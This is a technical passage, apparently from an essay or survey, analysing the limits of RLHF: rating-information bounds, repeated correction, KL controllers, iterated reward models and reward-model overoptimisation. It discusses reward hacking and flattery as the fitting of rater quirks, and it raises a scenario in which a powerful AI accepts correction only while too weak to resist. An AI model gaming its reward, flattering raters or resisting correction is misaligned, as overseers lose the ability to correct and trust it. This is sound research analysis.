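In the Gaussian example the reward model knew the raters' taste perfectly. A separate argument for a limit says that ratings carry too little information about what people want, however a developer uses them. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this as a chain:

U → H → Y

The target U is what people truly want in a given case, H is a rater's internal judgment of U, and Y is the label the rater gives. The judgment step (U to H) and the labelling step (H to Y) each have a capacity, which is the most information about the step's input that its output can carry. A label cannot carry more information about U than the smaller of these two capacities. Cao calls this limit, averaged over contexts, the total capacity C, and argues that the judgment step usually has the smaller capacity.

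To turn C into a minimum error, Cao imagines M equally likely targets. Each has an action that suits it, with a loss of at most ε, and that action has a loss of at least ε + Δ for every other target. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how reliably anyone can pick the right one of M possibilities from limited information. With C in bits, it gives

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

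or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets, so that ten yes-or-no answers would identify the right one, and count a wrong action as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. If C is 5 bits, every learner is wrong at least 40% of the time. If the label is a single yes or no that is itself wrong one time in five, C is 0.28 bits and the learner is wrong at least 87% of the time. Getting the error down to 10% takes at least 8 bits.

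The bound does not depend on the number of labels in the training set, so Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the error below it.

The theorem is correct for its setup, but the setup is narrow. The learner bases each action on one label, and every new label comes with a new target. The learner can use older labels to learn how to interpret feedback, but they contain no information about its current target. In RLHF, thousands of ratings often bear on the same question, such as whether people prefer short answers.

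If n raters independently judge one target, their labels together can carry up to n times as much information as one label. Replacing C with nC lowers the bound as n grows. With 0.28 bits per label and 1,024 targets, the bound reaches zero at 33 labels. This does not prove that 33 labels are enough, but a modest number is. If 15 people answer each of the ten yes-or-no questions, and each person is right 80% of the time, the majority answers to all ten questions are correct about 96% of the time. This takes 150 labels.

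The outcome is different when every rater loses the same information, as with the flat images of the robotic hand. Suppose five of the ten answers are completely hidden from all raters. Their labels together then carry at most 5 bits about the target, so the 40% minimum from Fano's bound holds for any number of labels. This bound can be quite loose, and the real error here is about 97% because the learner has to guess all five hidden answers, each with a 50% chance of being right.

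More labels therefore help with everything except what is missing from every rater's judgment. The remedy for those gaps is to show raters more, such as the view from a second camera.

Cao also suggests that once a model has learned everything useful in the labels, further optimisation fits the quirks of the raters, and that this could explain flattery and reward hacking. This is consistent with the mathematics, since any information in the labels that is not about the target must be about something else. But the bound does not include β, the learning rate or the number of updates, so it cannot be used to predict how strong a correction must be before the model starts fitting those quirks.

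*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) reaches a related limit from differences in memory. When two agents watch the same events, the one with less memory cannot distinguish some histories that the other can. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history and an agent with a single state distinguishes 289. If all classes are equally common, the first must send about log₂(781/289) ≈ 1.4 bits per step before the second can recover what it intends. Nixon lists human feedback to AI as an application, with the AI as the sender and the human as the receiver. The limit then applies to what a rater can understand about the model's behaviour, as in the case of the robotic hand. Nixon labels applications that do not follow directly from a theorem as qualitative.

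### Raters who mislead on some prompts

Raters may judge most prompts well but misjudge a particular kind, such as medical questions where a confident answer sounds right. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies this case with two imaginary environments whose true rewards differ only on a share α of prompts. On these hard prompts, the better action in one environment is the worse action in the other, and a label favours a given action with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. The learner can make up to n queries, choosing which prompts to ask about, and must work out which environment it is in.

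Let γ be the average reward lost by following the policy for the wrong environment. The theorem says that in at least one of the environments, any learner loses on average at least

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is close to 8ε². The exponent is the product of the number of queries, the share of them that can be on hard prompts, and the information in each label on those prompts.

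If 5% of prompts are hard and their labels lean by ε = 0.1, then κ is 0.081. The guaranteed loss is 0.25γ with no queries, 0.17γ after 100 and 0.004γ after 1,000. The gap that this theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

Gaikwad then gives the learner a flag that marks hard prompts. The learner draws prompts until it finds a flagged one, asks for a label, and repeats until a majority of the labels is decisive. To bring the expected loss down to η, the number of prompts it needs is at most

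(1/(2αε²)) · ln(γ/η)

With the same α and ε, reducing the loss to 0.01γ takes about 4,600 prompts, but raters need to label only the hard ones, about 230. Gaikwad counts all 4,600 as queries, which hides the main benefit of needing fewer labels. Without the flag, a learner that pools every label has to detect a lean of αε = 0.005 among mostly random answers, which would take about 92,000 labels with the same kind of majority test. If the flag catches only half of the hard prompts, the search takes twice as long, but the number of useful labels stays the same.

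But these two theorems do not prove that the flag is necessary. For a loss of 0.01γ, the lower bound is only about 800 queries, fewer than the 4,600 prompts that suffice with the flag. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²) when ε is small, and the lower bound also applies to a learner that already knows which prompts are hard.

The paper's description of the labels also doesn't match its proof. As described, a label favours the *truly better* action with probability ½ + ε in one environment and ½ − ε in the other. But the better action also switches between environments, so the two changes cancel and the labels have the same distribution in both. The proof assumes that the distributions differ.

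Taken literally, the description gives a much stronger result than the theorem. The raters lean toward the truth in one environment and away from it by the same amount in the other, and the learner can't tell from their labels which environment it is in. If the rewards in the two environments mirror each other, every learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it collects. Flagging where the raters may be wrong doesn't help, because a flag doesn't show the direction of the error. The learner needs some evidence that doesn't come from those raters, such as a few medical answers checked against patient outcomes.

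Gaikwad also argues that stronger optimisation shifts weight toward the hard prompts, because the proxy's errors make them look attractive. In the mathematics, training reweights the prompts, but in ordinary RLHF users choose the prompts and training changes only the answers, so the claim needs a different argument to apply there.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that RLHF cannot simultaneously represent the full range of human values, remain robust to attacks and changes in its inputs, and keep the required computation manageable. They call this the Alignment Trilemma. They estimate that the required computation grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context, and reaches about 10¹⁵ at d = 50.

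Almost all of that exponential requirement comes from demanding a worst-case guarantee for every possible context. Representing a large population takes far less data under the paper's own definition, which requires estimating people's average rating of a policy to within ε. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people gives the average for one policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and the sample does not have to grow with the population. About 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that a policy fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases of the kind tested. The exponential requirement arises only if contexts share no structure, so that performance in one cannot help predict performance in another, or if an adversary can search all of them for the worst.

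Sahoo and colleagues call their bounds "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required. They also write that current systems can improve a lot before they reach any such limit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the name Alignment Trilemma for a different set of three goals, which it presents as a checklist, and notes that a method can improve on all three at once.

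Other worst-case results about RLHF have also turned out to depend on details. Gölz and colleagues showed in 2025 that when users want different things, the policy from RLHF can fall short of the best average outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examined the problem for RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores, and in their subtitle they described RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

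### Where Bode's integral stops applying

Bode's integral is taken over frequencies, so it applies only to something that varies over time while a sensor keeps measuring it. During a single training run with a fixed reward model, the raters have already finished and provide no new measurements. The base model's defect is constant, and S and T in the Gaussian example are shares of constants, so there is no curve over frequencies to integrate.

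The faster loop between the language model and the reward model runs over time, and the step size acts as its gain. *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise* (Van Scoy and Lessard, 2021) describes ordinary gradient descent as faster but more sensitive to noise when the steps are larger.

*Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms* (2022) finds that slowing the algorithm down can make the effect of noise in the measured gradient as small as one likes. If the noise instead disturbs the parameters directly, slowing down increases its effect, and the smallest achievable variance grows in proportion to the settling time. The one-setting loop behaves the same way at low gain.

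But this inner loop steers toward answers the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good. Although small steps average out the randomness in which answers the model samples, they do not filter out the reward model's mistakes, which stay the same from the first update to the last.

Even in a loop where Bode's integral holds, it would not prevent feedback from removing a lasting fault, since the one-setting loop removes constant disturbances completely. A developer trying to remove a permanent habit, such as flattery, is limited by S + T = 1 at zero frequency, not by the waterbed effect.

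Repeated fine-tuning is closer to the feedback loop that engineers study, because raters judge the updated model and their ratings shape the next round. Its frequencies would be measured in cycles per round, and the relevant disturbances would be changes between rounds, such as a shift in the mix of users. But the classical integral assumes that the loop stays the same, and developers often change the reward model, the data and β between rounds. Five rounds, as in Llama 2, are also too few for an average over frequencies to be very informative.

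The argument about delay weakens for a similar reason. A developer can leave the model alone until the ratings of its current version arrive, because a language model's weights do not drift between updates. A thermostat, by contrast, has to work while the weather changes, and an unstable aircraft has to keep flying. Waiting for ratings slows training but does not make the loop unstable. The danger returns if training continues on old ratings. For example, if a developer fully corrected the model every round using ratings of the previous round's model, the delay would be one round and the gain 1, exactly at the stability limit. The model would then swing from too cautious to too bold and back every six rounds.

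As of December 2026, there appears to be no published Bode-type theorem for RLHF. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment needs formal control theory, but it offers examples and a layered classification of the places where developers can measure and control an AI system, rather than a theorem. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) comes closer, with Bode-like bounds for any causal controller that stabilises its system, including controllers that learn. A training algorithm might qualify as such a controller, but applying the bounds would still require a mathematical description of how a language model's behaviour changes between rounds and what disturbs it.

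Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Fundamental Limitations in Sequential Prediction and Recursive Algorithms*, prove that when an algorithm updates itself repeatedly under noise, the size of the change from one step to the next has a minimum. That minimum depends on how unpredictable the current noise is given the past noise and the starting point. This limits how steady a noisy training process can become, but not how close it gets to the right target.

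Two other results concern loops that run on imperfect feedback over time. In *Human-in-the-loop* (2025), a person's preferences tune a physical system while it operates. If the system is stable on its own, it is guaranteed to stay within a bound that widens as the tuning steps get larger. Stronger correction therefore weakens the guarantee, but the result does not address amplification at other frequencies.

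*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller that adjusts a setting after each round to keep its average loss near a target, using feedback that may be noisy and late. Feedback that arrives up to D rounds late loosens the guarantee on the average loss by a term that shrinks in proportion to D/t after t rounds. Random noise with mean zero and size σ adds a second term, which shrinks in proportion to σ/√t. With σ = 0.5, the noise term at 95% confidence is about 0.12 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000. The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so the loss in individual rounds can still swing above and below the target. If feedback errors are only known to be no larger than σ, and need not average to zero, the guarantee worsens by up to σ, and more rounds do not reduce that amount.

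## The case that repeated correction is the remedy

A single RLHF run sets the balance between a model's faults and its raters' errors using the ratings developers had collected when it began. Proponents of repeated correction argue that developers don't need to get that balance right the first time, because they can examine the trained model, collect new ratings of its outputs and correct the faults that remain.

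### The rocket argument

Advocates of this view compare AI alignment to sending a rocket to Mars. Spacecraft get there because they measure their course and fire thrusters to correct it, so a slightly wrong launch angle hardly matters. Engineers who had never thought of steering a rocket in flight might reasonably conclude that nobody could reach Mars, because they would have to calculate a perfect launch angle, and turbulence on the way up would still turn a tiny error into a miss of millions of kilometres.

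The argument is mainly about AI systems that keep learning or help to build their own successors. Much writing on alignment assumes that developers must give such a system exactly the right values in advance, because any error could grow as the system changes. Advocates of feedback agree that this plan would fail. They propose testing the system at every stage and correcting it whenever it drifts, which fits the general case for control theory in *Out of Control*.

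In their account, a system with feedback can tolerate a poor starting point, as long as the start is not so bad that disaster comes before the first correction. Feedback also works with a crude model of the system, because most systems behave roughly linearly close to the target and good control keeps them there. Finally, a controller can be far simpler than the thing it controls. A thermostat works without any model of air currents, so fairly simple overseers might be able to keep a much more capable AI on course.

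Repeated correction depends on four conditions. Developers need sensors, such as behavioural tests and readings of the model's internals, that cover the ways it could go wrong. They also need actuators, ways of changing the model such as fine-tuning or steering. An actuator can be imprecise, but it has to push in the right direction, or each correction will make the error worse. The target has to be definite enough for developers to measure how far the model is from it. Finally, the delay between a fault and its correction has to be short.

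The advocates argue that delay is less of a problem for software than for aircraft, because developers can pause an AI system after each round of changes for as long as the tests take. Even if they couldn't, changes that require retraining a large model take weeks or months, which gives people time to take part.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that rocket engineers know the laws of motion, while nobody knows the equivalent laws for an AI that improves itself. Finding those laws is the hard part, and control theory offers at most a framework for the search. The advocates' partial answer is that a crude model is enough near the target. This assumes that small changes have small effects, but critics reply that a small change to an AI, or a new capability crossing some threshold, could alter its behaviour abruptly.

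Another objection is that the first powerful system will already have the wrong goals, and will accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Many people who expect alignment to fail expect this, rather than small errors that grow. The rocket argument assumes a starting model that is reasonably well aligned and open to correction. Its advocates think some current models may qualify, but the argument does not show that they do.

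The most important objection for human ratings is about measurement. Engineers need control theory because they can measure an error but can't remove it at once. A plane's control surfaces, for example, can only push so hard. Developers of a language model can change any weight they like, but they can't reliably measure how far the model is from good behaviour, and feedback doesn't solve that problem. If they could measure it, ordinary training would close the gap. The advocates concede part of this, since they expect that observing a model fully will take major advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

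Repeated correction can still help when the measurement is imperfect. Training moves a model toward kinds of answers that its raters have never seen, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolated from other answers. New ratings replace that extrapolation with evidence. Several existing feedback loops in machine learning show how much this helps.

### A controller for the KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built two feedback loops into one of the first systems that trained a language model on human comparisons. The simpler loop controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Runs with the same penalty weight β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The team therefore had a program adjust β during training:

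e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1·e)

If the model has moved too far, e is positive and the penalty rises. The limits on e keep each change in β to at most 2%, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. The team set the target at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description, and kept β fixed for summaries.

Each update multiplies β, so log β adds up the errors over time. This is integral action, and the loop can settle only when the KL divergence equals its target. The loop also meets every condition of the rocket argument. The program calculates the divergence from the two models' probabilities, so the only sensor error comes from sampling. The direction of the correction is known, the target is a number, and there is almost no delay.

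But the loop controls only distance, and a model at the target distance can still be bad. Choosing that target requires another measurement, such as human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports human ratings for models trained with different fixed values of β. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

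Even this loop can go wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because the model had moved so far that the penalty outweighed everything else. This looks like ordinary overshoot, with the penalty catching up only after the model had gone too far.

Adaptive penalties are now one option among several. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, kept the penalty weight β constant. *Pixelis* (2026), which describes a visual reasoning system, uses a full PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The controller holds the KL divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 and is tuned to keep overshoot below 10%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization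 via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the controller responds to the sign of the average reward instead of a KL target, because the reward's scale is not known in advance.

### Holding an average error rate

A controller can also act on the rate of mistakes itself. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, consider a system with a single setting λ, where a higher λ means more caution. (Their main formula has the opposite sign, so that a higher λ means bolder decisions.) After each decision the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

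λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − target)

Here η is the step size. A bad outcome makes the system more cautious, and a good one lets it relax a little. Adding up the first t updates and rearranging gives

average loss = target + [λ(t+1) − λ(1)] / (ηt)

The last term shrinks toward zero unless λ keeps climbing. To rule that out, the proof assumes that enough caution eventually works. There has to be some level λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or above it for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is no higher than the target. The guarantee is then

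average loss ≤ target + [(λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K] / t

This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. Suppose the target is 0.05, λ_safe is 2 above the starting value and K = 1. After 1,000 rounds, the average loss is at most 0.071 with η = 0.1. Stronger correction tightens the guarantee in this loop, so with η = 0.5 the average loss is at most 0.055.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With η = 50, the robot adapted too slowly and hit someone. With η at 100, 500 or 1,000, it had no collisions and crossed in 16 or 17 seconds instead of 20. It still came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone in those runs, because the rule controls only the average distance. A robot fixed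 at high caution never got across.

The robot can measure its distance from people directly. Suppose instead that the loss comes from raters who flag only half of the harmful answers. A controller with a target of 5% will loosen its restrictions until raters flag 5% of answers, and by then 10% are harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* showed that the effects of random errors and delays fade over time, but those of a bias can last.

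For language models, the assumption that enough caution eventually works also depends on what the loss includes. If the loss includes only harm, a safe level of caution exists, because a model that refuses every request causes little direct harm. There may be no such level if the loss also includes unhelpful refusals.

### When retraining changes the data

Repeated correction is also more complicated when the model affects the data used to correct it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the new model changes the interest rates, which changes the data again.

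Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear when the bank uses that model. Each round of retraining picks the parameters that best fit the data produced by the last model. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition under which retraining converges to a unique stable model as

ε < γ/c

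The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it rises around the best parameters. The constant c is the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. So retraining settles if the data shift only a little when the model changes and the loss has a definite minimum.

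Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The model predicts ½ + θX and learns by minimising squared error, so each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and θ starts at 0, the first three rounds give 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and θ approaches about 0.267. At that limit, the model's prediction matches the chance of heads that results from using the model.

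The model at θ = 0.267 is still not the best one. Its average squared error is 0.179, compared with 0.170 at θ = 0.4, because bolder predictions make this coin more predictable. Retraining never settles on the better model because each round treats the data as fixed, so it moves away from 0.4 even if it starts there.

Retraining can diverge, for example when the outcome can be any number and averages 1 + 1.5θ when the model predicts θ. With squared error, γ/c is 1, so ε = 1.5 is too large. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125. A prediction of −2 would be consistent, but each round increases the distance from it by 50%.

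Smaller corrections only slow the growth in error here. If each round moves a fraction g of the way to the new best fit, the distance from −2 still grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5g. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that when ε is γ/c or more, retraining by gradient steps can fail for any positive step sizes. Smaller corrections do help if the data move the opposite way. If the outcome averages 1 − 1.5θ, full retraining overshoots by more each round, but moving halfway reverses the error's sign and shrinks it to a quarter of its size each round. Developers would therefore need to know both how strongly the data react and in which direction.

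In RLHF, each round's model writes the answers that people rate next, and raters' tastes may shift as they read more of them. But the convergence theorem requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge even when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The theorem helps explain how repeated correction could diverge, but it doesn't guarantee that an RLHF pipeline will converge.

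### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In the second loop built by Ziegler and colleagues, raters judged the model's new answers during training. The team trained a reward model at the start and retrained it 19 times as labels came in. When labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they arrived, which is the remedy for delay proposed in the rocket argument.

They compared this system with one whose raters had seen only the original model's answers. Each system used 60,000 labels. People preferred the summaries from the system with fresh ratings for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71%.) On the simpler tasks of writing cheerful or vivid text, fresh ratings made no difference.

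Fresh ratings did not stop the models from writing summaries largely by copying. Whole copied sentences made up 71% of the output for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and every retrained reward model learned from the same pool of raters. The researchers had not wanted the model to learn to copy, although the quick test had some value, since they found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate.

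Because the loop was fast, some of a careless rater's labels could already have gone into the reward model by the time the labelling company identified that person. The team recommended that developers work in separate batches, collecting ratings, training with a frozen reward model, and only then collecting more. The longer delay leaves time to check the ratings.

Wolf and colleagues tested such batches in a simulation. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human raters, so the researchers could calculate the true reward at any point. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a much smaller proxy reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a language model with 410 million parameters. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

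After one round, the true reward collapsed and fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. The proxy and true rewards moved closer together with each round, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the reward model then had more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest round also did much better than the first one, even though both had the same number of labels. This suggests that rating the model's current answers helps even without more data.

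The results give less support to the claim that feedback tolerates a poor starting point. The most reliable method was to discard the trained model after each round and start again from the original, keeping only the better reward model. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had overoptimised early did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a weighted average of old and new models gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

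Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's answers. This explanation fits the Gaussian example, where the strength of correction is proportional to the variance of the behaviour. When a model gives almost the same answer every time, raters have little to choose between and training has little to reinforce.

This experiment could not test whether repetition corrects raters' mistakes, because it defined true reward as the simulated raters' scores, which left no mistakes to correct. From round to round, the proxy got better at matching those scores.

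### Training on stale answers

Delay has become a practical problem in training because large systems no longer wait for every answer before updating the model. Some machines generate answers while others run the updates, so an update may use answers from a version of the model many updates old. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied this delay and the learning rate together in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The machines generating answers received the current model only every 8, 16 or 32 updates.

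The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 1×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stable | Stable | 64 | 32 |
| 16 | Stable | 160 | 64 | 32 |
| 32 | 320 | 160 | 64 | 32 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the refresh interval. Runs were stable when the product was 1.6×10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2×10⁻⁶ or more. Further runs with an interval of 32 narrowed the boundary to between 2.56×10⁻⁶ and 3.2×10⁻⁶. So doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest stable correction, as in the control-theory bound for long delays.

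The mechanism seems to be different, though. In the delayed control loop, late corrections overshoot and the system swings back and forth. Song and colleagues propose that stale answers reinforce the direction the model is already moving, so it drifts steadily until training breaks down. They assume this reinforcement in their mathematical model and do not prove that it happens.

Among the runs that collapsed, the learning rate alone determined when. Each collapsed when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2×10⁻⁵. Lowering the learning rate may therefore only delay the collapse, and some unstable runs improved for a long time before collapsing.

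Other experiments suggest that the limit depends heavily on the update rule. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable without delay, but with delays of 8, 16 and 32 updates it collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. Before the collapses, successive updates had started to point in similar directions. Reducing the part of each update that repeated the previous one kept training stable even at long delays.

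*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% for intervals from 8 to 128 updates, using a different update rule on a model of the same size. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes limiting each update based on the age of its data. In control theory, too, a better-designed controller can exceed the simple delay bound.

The harm from delay is hard to measure because harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more often out of date when they arrive. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the current model passed their checks 58.9% of the time, against 55.6% for answers that were one update old, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty.

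Throwing away late answers to counter delay can introduce a systematic error. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that this can favour short responses, because long ones take more time to write.

In all these experiments a program checked the answers, and a correct solution stays correct whichever version of the model wrote it. Human ratings are different because they reach the model through a reward model, which is accurate mainly for the kinds of answers that raters have seen. The closest evidence on human ratings collected later in training is the comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, in which using only old ratings clearly hurt results for summaries but not for the simpler tasks.

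### Which conditions ratings can meet

Human ratings can meet the condition on delay because developers can stop and wait for them. They can usually meet the condition on actuators too, because training moves a model toward what raters prefer. Training works less well once the model's answers have lost their variety, so it makes sense for developers to keep earlier versions they can return to.

In RLHF, the raters' verdict serves as both the sensor and the target of the feedback loop. The loop therefore has no separate measurement of how far the model is from what its developers wanted, and repeating the correction does not add one.

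Extending the Gaussian example shows this. Suppose each round starts from the last round's model, measures the KL penalty from that model, and moves halfway to the raters' favourite point, with the variance held fixed. A fault of size 1 that raters judge correctly shrinks to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 over four rounds. If a behaviour was fine at the start but the raters' favourite point is off by 1, the model's error grows to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16. Four gentle rounds therefore have the same effect as one strong round that removes 15/16 of the fault and adds 15/16 of the bias.

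If someone points out the raters' mistake after the second round and they stop making it, the error falls from 3/4 to 3/8 and then to 3/16. Repeated correction can therefore undo the effect of biased ratings, which a single run cannot, but someone has to discover the bias first. Feedback corrects the errors that raters detect and leaves the raters' own bias in place. Ziegler and colleagues measured how much their models copied by counting the copied sentences, which did not depend on the raters' judgment.

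## The case that the shape of the rating error decides

The two views so far treat a rating error as an offset. Raters prefer answers at b when the best ones are at 0, and stronger correction moves the model toward b. In the third view, each answer has its own error, and the effect of strong correction depends on how common very large errors are and whether errors are related to quality.

Let V be the true value of an answer and X the reward model's error on it, so that the proxy reward is

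U = V + X

Suppose for now that X is independent of V, meaning that an answer's quality gives no information about its error. X can still do harm, because a frozen reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same answer, so training can favour answers with large errors.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Let V and X follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero and variances σV² and σX². To find the average true value of answers with score u, subtract a multiple cU from V and choose c so that the remainder is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is σV², and the variance of U is σV² + σX², so c is the first divided by the second. For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score, and

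E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σX²)

where E stands for the average. If the variances are equal, half of any score is real. An answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. This is regression to the mean, the effect that makes the top scorers on one exam do less well on the next. The real share doesn't depend on u, so stronger selection wastes half its effort but never makes the answers worse.

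Best-of-n sampling shows what the effort costs. If no two answers tie, let q be the chosen answer's rank among all possible answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. With selection, q has density n·q^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log q] = log n − (n − 1)/n

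The last step uses E[log q] = −1/n. The table takes σV = σX = 1.

| n | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true value | True value with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

Sampling 64 times as many answers less than doubles the true gain, but this would also be the case with a perfect reward model.

The amount of rating data sets another ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider answers with independent, normally distributed true rewards. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats satisfies

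true gain ≤ σV · √(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nobody can do better on average than to pick the best of those. With M = 33,000 and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 6.5 nats cannot raise it. Each further nat that is to be of use takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The same ceiling holds whether the labels are exact or noisy. It is probably too low for real reward models, which can learn about one answer from ratings of similar ones.

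### Light-tailed errors

With a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of errors, so the true values end up distributed exactly as if the reward model had made no mistakes.

For example, when σV = σX = 1 and β = 0.5, the average true value rises from 0 to 2 with or without the errors. The errors double the KL divergence from 2 nats to 4, because the model also moves toward answers that the reward model overrates. The errors therefore don't reduce the gain in true value if the developer fixes β, but they do if the developer fixes a KL budget.

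*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this into a general theorem. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and answers can be arbitrarily good, the average true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise.

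The theorem needs a slightly stricter condition than light tails, because the optimum exists only if the average of e^(X/β) is finite. This average is always finite for normal errors. But if the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), which counts as light-tailed, the average is infinite when β is 1 or less, so no optimum exists.

If ratings have such errors and V is normal with σV = 1, selecting only answers rated above a threshold raises their average true value toward 1 but no further, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues' separate theorem about thresholds doesn't cover this case, because it requires the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, to shrink to zero as t grows. Under that condition, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

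### Heavy-tailed errors

If the errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach any proxy reward one cares to name while their KL divergence from the base model is as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs them. Pick a large threshold t and make errors above it more common, so that they occur with probability c/t. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

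(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

The logarithm grows more slowly than t in a heavy-tailed distribution, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. The same construction works for a language model because the score depends only on the finished text, and a model can produce any distribution of texts one token at a time.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Each row of the table describes one altered policy.

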